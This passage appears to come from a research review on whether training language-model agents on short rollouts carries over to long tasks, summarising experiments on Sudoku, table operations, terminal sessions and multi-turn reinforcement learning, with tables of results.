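Summaries and a larger budget raised the score by 16.9 points without any new training, and the special training added another 9.6. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also improved when it could work from summaries, so a developer can get some carry-over just by changing how the model runs.

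Rounds can't be arbitrarily short. Cutting them from 16,000 tokens to 8,000 made little difference to the untrained model. At 4,000 tokens, nearly half the attempts ended before reaching an answer, and performance dropped substantially. The summaries then contained too little progress to build on, and the model tended to start over.

The model trained only on mathematics but also improved on science questions, from 23.3% to 34.1%. All of these problems have a single answer that the model can attempt in every round, whereas most steps of a long software task produce nothing a checker could score as a finished answer. SUPO's gains from extra rounds of summarization are some evidence of the same effect in agents.

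### When four steps don't prepare a model for eight

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which training on short rollouts failed almost completely to carry over to long tasks. The agent transforms tables with simple operations, such as sorting or filtering rows. At each step it sees the tables made so far and chooses which of two tool calls should come next. It may make up to twice as many calls as the task needs, so it can recover from some mistakes.

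A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate correct actions on four-step tasks completed all 20 four-step test tasks, but only 5 of 20 with eight steps and none with 16. Independent errors can't easily explain this drop. Even if the true success rate on four steps were only 86%, about the lowest that fits 20 successes in 20 attempts, independent errors would still allow a success rate of 74% on eight steps and 55% on 16.

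The model could learn the longer tasks, since a copy trained on 16-step tasks completed 17 of 20. The problem seems to be the growing collection of tables. When Nie and colleagues hid the contents of all tables except those needed for the next step, the model trained on four-step tasks completed all 20 eight-step tasks and 18 of the 20 tasks with 16 steps, with no change to its weights.

This shortened view also gave the model a hint, because the only visible table was the relevant one. Naming the relevant table while showing all of them raised success on 16-step tasks from 0 to 7 out of 20, and hiding the other tables as well raised it to 19. The hint explains part of the improvement, but having less text to read doesn't seem to explain the rest by itself, because adding eight irrelevant tables to eight-step tasks hardly changed the results.

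Three models trained on 16-step tasks with the shortened view completed every test task in that view but none when they could see all the tables. A developer who shortens the context to make training easier may therefore have to shorten it in the same way when the model is in use.

A second experiment used a 27-billion-parameter model in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. After training on tasks of at most 24 actions, the model completed 26 of 30 attempts at new short tasks but only 5 of 30 at tasks of 41 to 100 actions. The long tasks were also of different kinds, so length may not be the cause. With longer tasks added to the training, the model matched the correct next action more often (82% instead of 70%) but completed fewer attempts overall (27 of 90 instead of 46).

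### Recovery and over-persistence

Cutting training examples short can also remove the parts where things go wrong. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate about 59,400 command-line sessions by a stronger model. They kept the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each session and tested the resulting models on Terminal-Bench, with eight attempts per task.

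| Tokens kept | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from a failure | Tasks solved at least once | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 61 | 24 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 | 97 | 72 | 25 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 | 111 | 82 | 29 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 | 110 | 83 | 26 | 51 hours |

Most of the gain up to 12,000 tokens came from attempts in which the agent diagnosed a failure and recovered. Agents trained on the shortest sessions tended to give up too soon. From 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, the number of successes stayed the same while the average successful attempt grew from 10.8 to 12.7 turns. Dang and colleagues call this over-persistence, in which the agent learns to keep working on simple tasks that need no more work.

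The longest setting still had one advantage in that there were fewer tasks the agent solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Using the long sessions more carefully also helped. Dang and colleagues first trained on 8,000 tokens per session and then on 16,000 tokens of selected long sessions, favouring those whose later parts the model could already predict fairly well. The best version succeeded 126 times. Long examples were therefore useful, but training on all of them from the start worked poorly.

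This experiment is an imperfect test of training on short tasks because it used only the first 4,000 tokens of long sessions. A complete short task includes the final check and the decision to stop, which those truncated sessions lack. The missing endings may explain part of the early quitting.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, looked at similar behaviour after reinforcement learning on the agent's own attempts. They compared Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters before and after training, and varied the number of turns allowed in the test. The table shows how often the smaller model succeeded at least once in eight attempts. BudgetMix is their modified training method.

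| Task and maximum turns | Turns allowed | Before training | After GRPO | After GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, a grid game (70) | 25% | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| | 100% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT, programming (10) | 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| | 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| BFCL, tool calls (24) | 25% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| | 100% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
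| InterCode-SQL, database queries (10) | 25% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
| | 100% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

GRPO helped on every task when all the turns were available, but with a quarter of them it had no benefit or made the model slightly worse.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the models from before and after training in identical situations. The trained model chose the better next action in 47% of cases in programming and 43% in the grid game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. After these mistakes, the trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original model. Its advantage also appeared mainly in the later turns.

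These results support the case for full-length training, because an agent can only learn to recover from mistakes if its rollouts are long enough for it to make and fix them. They seem to conflict with WisPaper's explanation of the Sudoku results, which attributes the carry-over to better accuracy at each step. The difference may come from the tasks. A programming agent can test its code and try again, so training can reward a good second attempt as much as a good first one. In Sudoku, each cell has one correct value, and a wrong entry makes the rest of the puzzle harder.

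BudgetMix limits each training task to a random share of the usual number of turns, from 10% to 100%, and tells the model how many turns remain. The average limit is about 55% of the maximum. This training greatly improved results when the model had few turns and slightly improved them when it had all the turns available. Training can thus include many shorter rollouts without losing the benefits of long ones, at least when some rollouts remain at full length.

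### Conditions that favour carry-over

The experiments differ in what they count as length, and Wang et al.'s distinction between required and realized horizon helps separate them. Kim et al., Motwani et al. and Nie et al. lengthened what the task required, whereas Wu et al., Dang et al. and Zhu et al. changed how much text or how many turns the model could use.

| Source | Model size (parameters) | Training | Tasks | Training length | Test length | Carry-over |
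|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Mainly 1.7 billion | Reinforcement | Sudoku | 20–30 empty cells | 45 | Partial |
| Motwani and colleagues | 3 billion | Reinforcement | Chained word problems | 1–5 problems | 6–8 | Weak |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 billion | Reinforcement with summaries | Competition mathematics | 16,000 tokens per round | 512,000 in total | Strong |
| Nie and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Supervised | Table operations | 4 steps | 8 and 16 | Almost none, unless irrelevant tables were hidden |
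| Dang and colleagues | 8 billion | Supervised | Command-line work | First 4,000 tokens | Whole tasks | Less recovery than with longer examples |

In these results, training on short rollouts carries over better when late steps look like early ones. The Sudoku board, the summaries in Reasoning Cache and the shortened view of the tables all stay roughly the same size, however much work came before. By contrast, the full view of the tables keeps changing as results accumulate. This is also a reason to use compaction, which may make training on short contexts more useful, provided the model sees the same kind of summary in training and in use.

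Whether short training carries over also depends on whether the long task requires a new skill. Sudoku puzzles with more empty cells didn't require new techniques, but chained problems required the model to track intermediate values, which single problems don't teach. A short training task should therefore include at least a few dependent steps and some chances to make and correct mistakes.

The training method probably matters too. In supervised training, the model learns from correct histories, so its own early mistakes can lead to situations it has never seen, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts, including the mistakes. The failures in the supervised experiments may therefore overstate the problem for reinforcement learning, but a fair comparison would need to test both methods on the same tasks.

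Larger models may also do better on long tasks. Without any training on the table tasks, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 16 of 20 tasks that were 16 steps long, with all the tables visible, while an 8-billion-parameter one completed none. The larger model was also from a newer generation, so size may not fully explain the difference. Even so, results from models of a few billion parameters could underestimate how well training on short rollouts carries over in leading models.

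Developers often avoid relying on carry-over by lengthening rollouts as the model improves, as Liu and colleagues did with KLong's time limits. *Long-MDR* (2026), which describes a research agent, starts training with a low limit on tool calls and raises it in stages to 75 turns. A run that allowed 75 turns from the start did about as well early on as one that allowed 25, then got worse as training continued. The paper explains that early in training, long rollouts mostly add poor actions taken after the agent has already gone wrong.

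The best turn limit may also be lower than the developer's compute allows. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) compared GRPO runs limited to 15 and 50 turns on tasks with simulated apps and tool calls. Beyond a certain point, extra turns increased the compute per training step without measurably increasing the reward. The paper's method, which adjusts the limit during training, used 25% fewer tokens per step than GRPO at the midpoint of training. These results are weak evidence about tasks that need more turns than the limit allows.

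Most of the direct tests cover small increases in length. The longest Sudoku puzzles were 1.5 times the training length, the longest chains 1.6 times and the longest table tasks four times. A ten-hour task is 30 times as long as a 20-minute rollout, and Lambert's figures imply factors from ten to 10,000. Only Reasoning Cache tests a factor of about 30, and it used mathematics problems that the model could attempt again from a short summary, without any risk of damaging files or other people's work.
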